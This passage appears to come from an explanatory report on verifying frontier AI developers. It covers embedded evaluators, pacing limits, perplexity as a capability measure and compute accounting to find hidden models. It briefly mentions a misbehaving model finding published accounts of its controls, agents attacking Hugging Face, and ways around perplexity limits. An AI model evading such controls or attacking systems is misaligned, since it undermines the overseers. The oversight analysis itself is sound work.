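Evaluators also depend on the company's goodwill, and this objection is the hardest to answer. A company may not invite back an organisation that publishes a harsh report. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators rotate, disclose conflicts of interest, avoid significant commercial ties to the company, and have colleagues outside it review their findings. These measures reduce the pressure on individual evaluators but not on the organisation they work for, whose influence comes from its access to the company.

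Voluntary access is also unfair to the companies that grant it. They risk bad publicity, and a court might force the release of confidential findings, as one did with a security firm's report on a data breach at the bank Capital One. California is now suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, so that worry is plausible. A competitor that refuses access avoids both risks. A law requiring every large developer to host evaluators would address the unfairness and much of the dependence on goodwill, if the companies couldn't choose their own evaluators.

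Detailed reports could help rivals. Charnock and colleagues would limit what the public sees, delay some information, and bind outsiders with confidentiality agreements. They accept that these measures can't remove the risk to a company's reputation, but a company with alarming practices arguably shouldn't be protected from that risk. Delaney and colleagues add that a misbehaving model might find a published account of the controls on it, so report writers should consider this when deciding what to leave out.

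### Would pacing limits cover unreleased models?

Late in 2026 the heads of both companies began to argue for "pacing", or slowing the growth of AI abilities so that safety work can keep up. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that on 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. Amodei's principles for legislation include a speed limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

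On a natural reading, both would cover unreleased models. A limit on ability doesn't depend on who can use the model, and AI that builds its successor does so inside the company. Applying either one only to released models would encourage secrecy, as the MONITOR Act might. But the wording of any agreement would matter a great deal, because it could count a limit as broken when the developer trained the model, when staff started using it, or when customers did. A company might prefer the last of these.

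OpenAI's leaders suggested measuring ability by perplexity, an idea from their chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next, then:

**perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)**

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. If that probability rose to one in four, its perplexity would fall to 4. Anyone with access to a model's predicted probabilities can calculate perplexity during training, long before release, which makes it convenient for checking internal models.

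A measure based on perplexity is also easy to get around. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), chief science officer Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and that using it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Such training can make a model a much better agent without making it better at predicting text. Perplexity also describes only one model at a time, while hundreds of agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face, sharing what they learned.

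To verify a limit, evaluators would need at least the model itself, test text that the developer had never seen, and confidence that the company had no stronger model elsewhere. That confidence is the hardest to get, because an evaluator can examine every model on the company's list and still miss an unlisted one.

Evaluators could look for a hidden model by accounting for computing power, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each doing about 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, and evaluators can trace 97% of their use over 90 days to known projects. The missing 3% is about 9 × 10^24 calculations. That is less than a tenth of the 10^26 at which American state laws begin to apply, so the company probably couldn't have trained a leading model from scratch. But it could easily have given an existing model a lot of extra reinforcement learning,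 which a perplexity limit would fail to detect.

Even this assumes good records, and METR found that developers vary in how thoroughly they track their own computing. Charnock and colleagues list checking compliance with pacing limits as a possible future task for embedded evaluators, who would need internal records and access to the staff responsible. Amodei calls such evaluators the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable. They could plausibly check compliance at a company that cooperated, but not at one that refused to let them in. Amodei also expects verification to be a serious challenge in any agreement with authoritarian governments.
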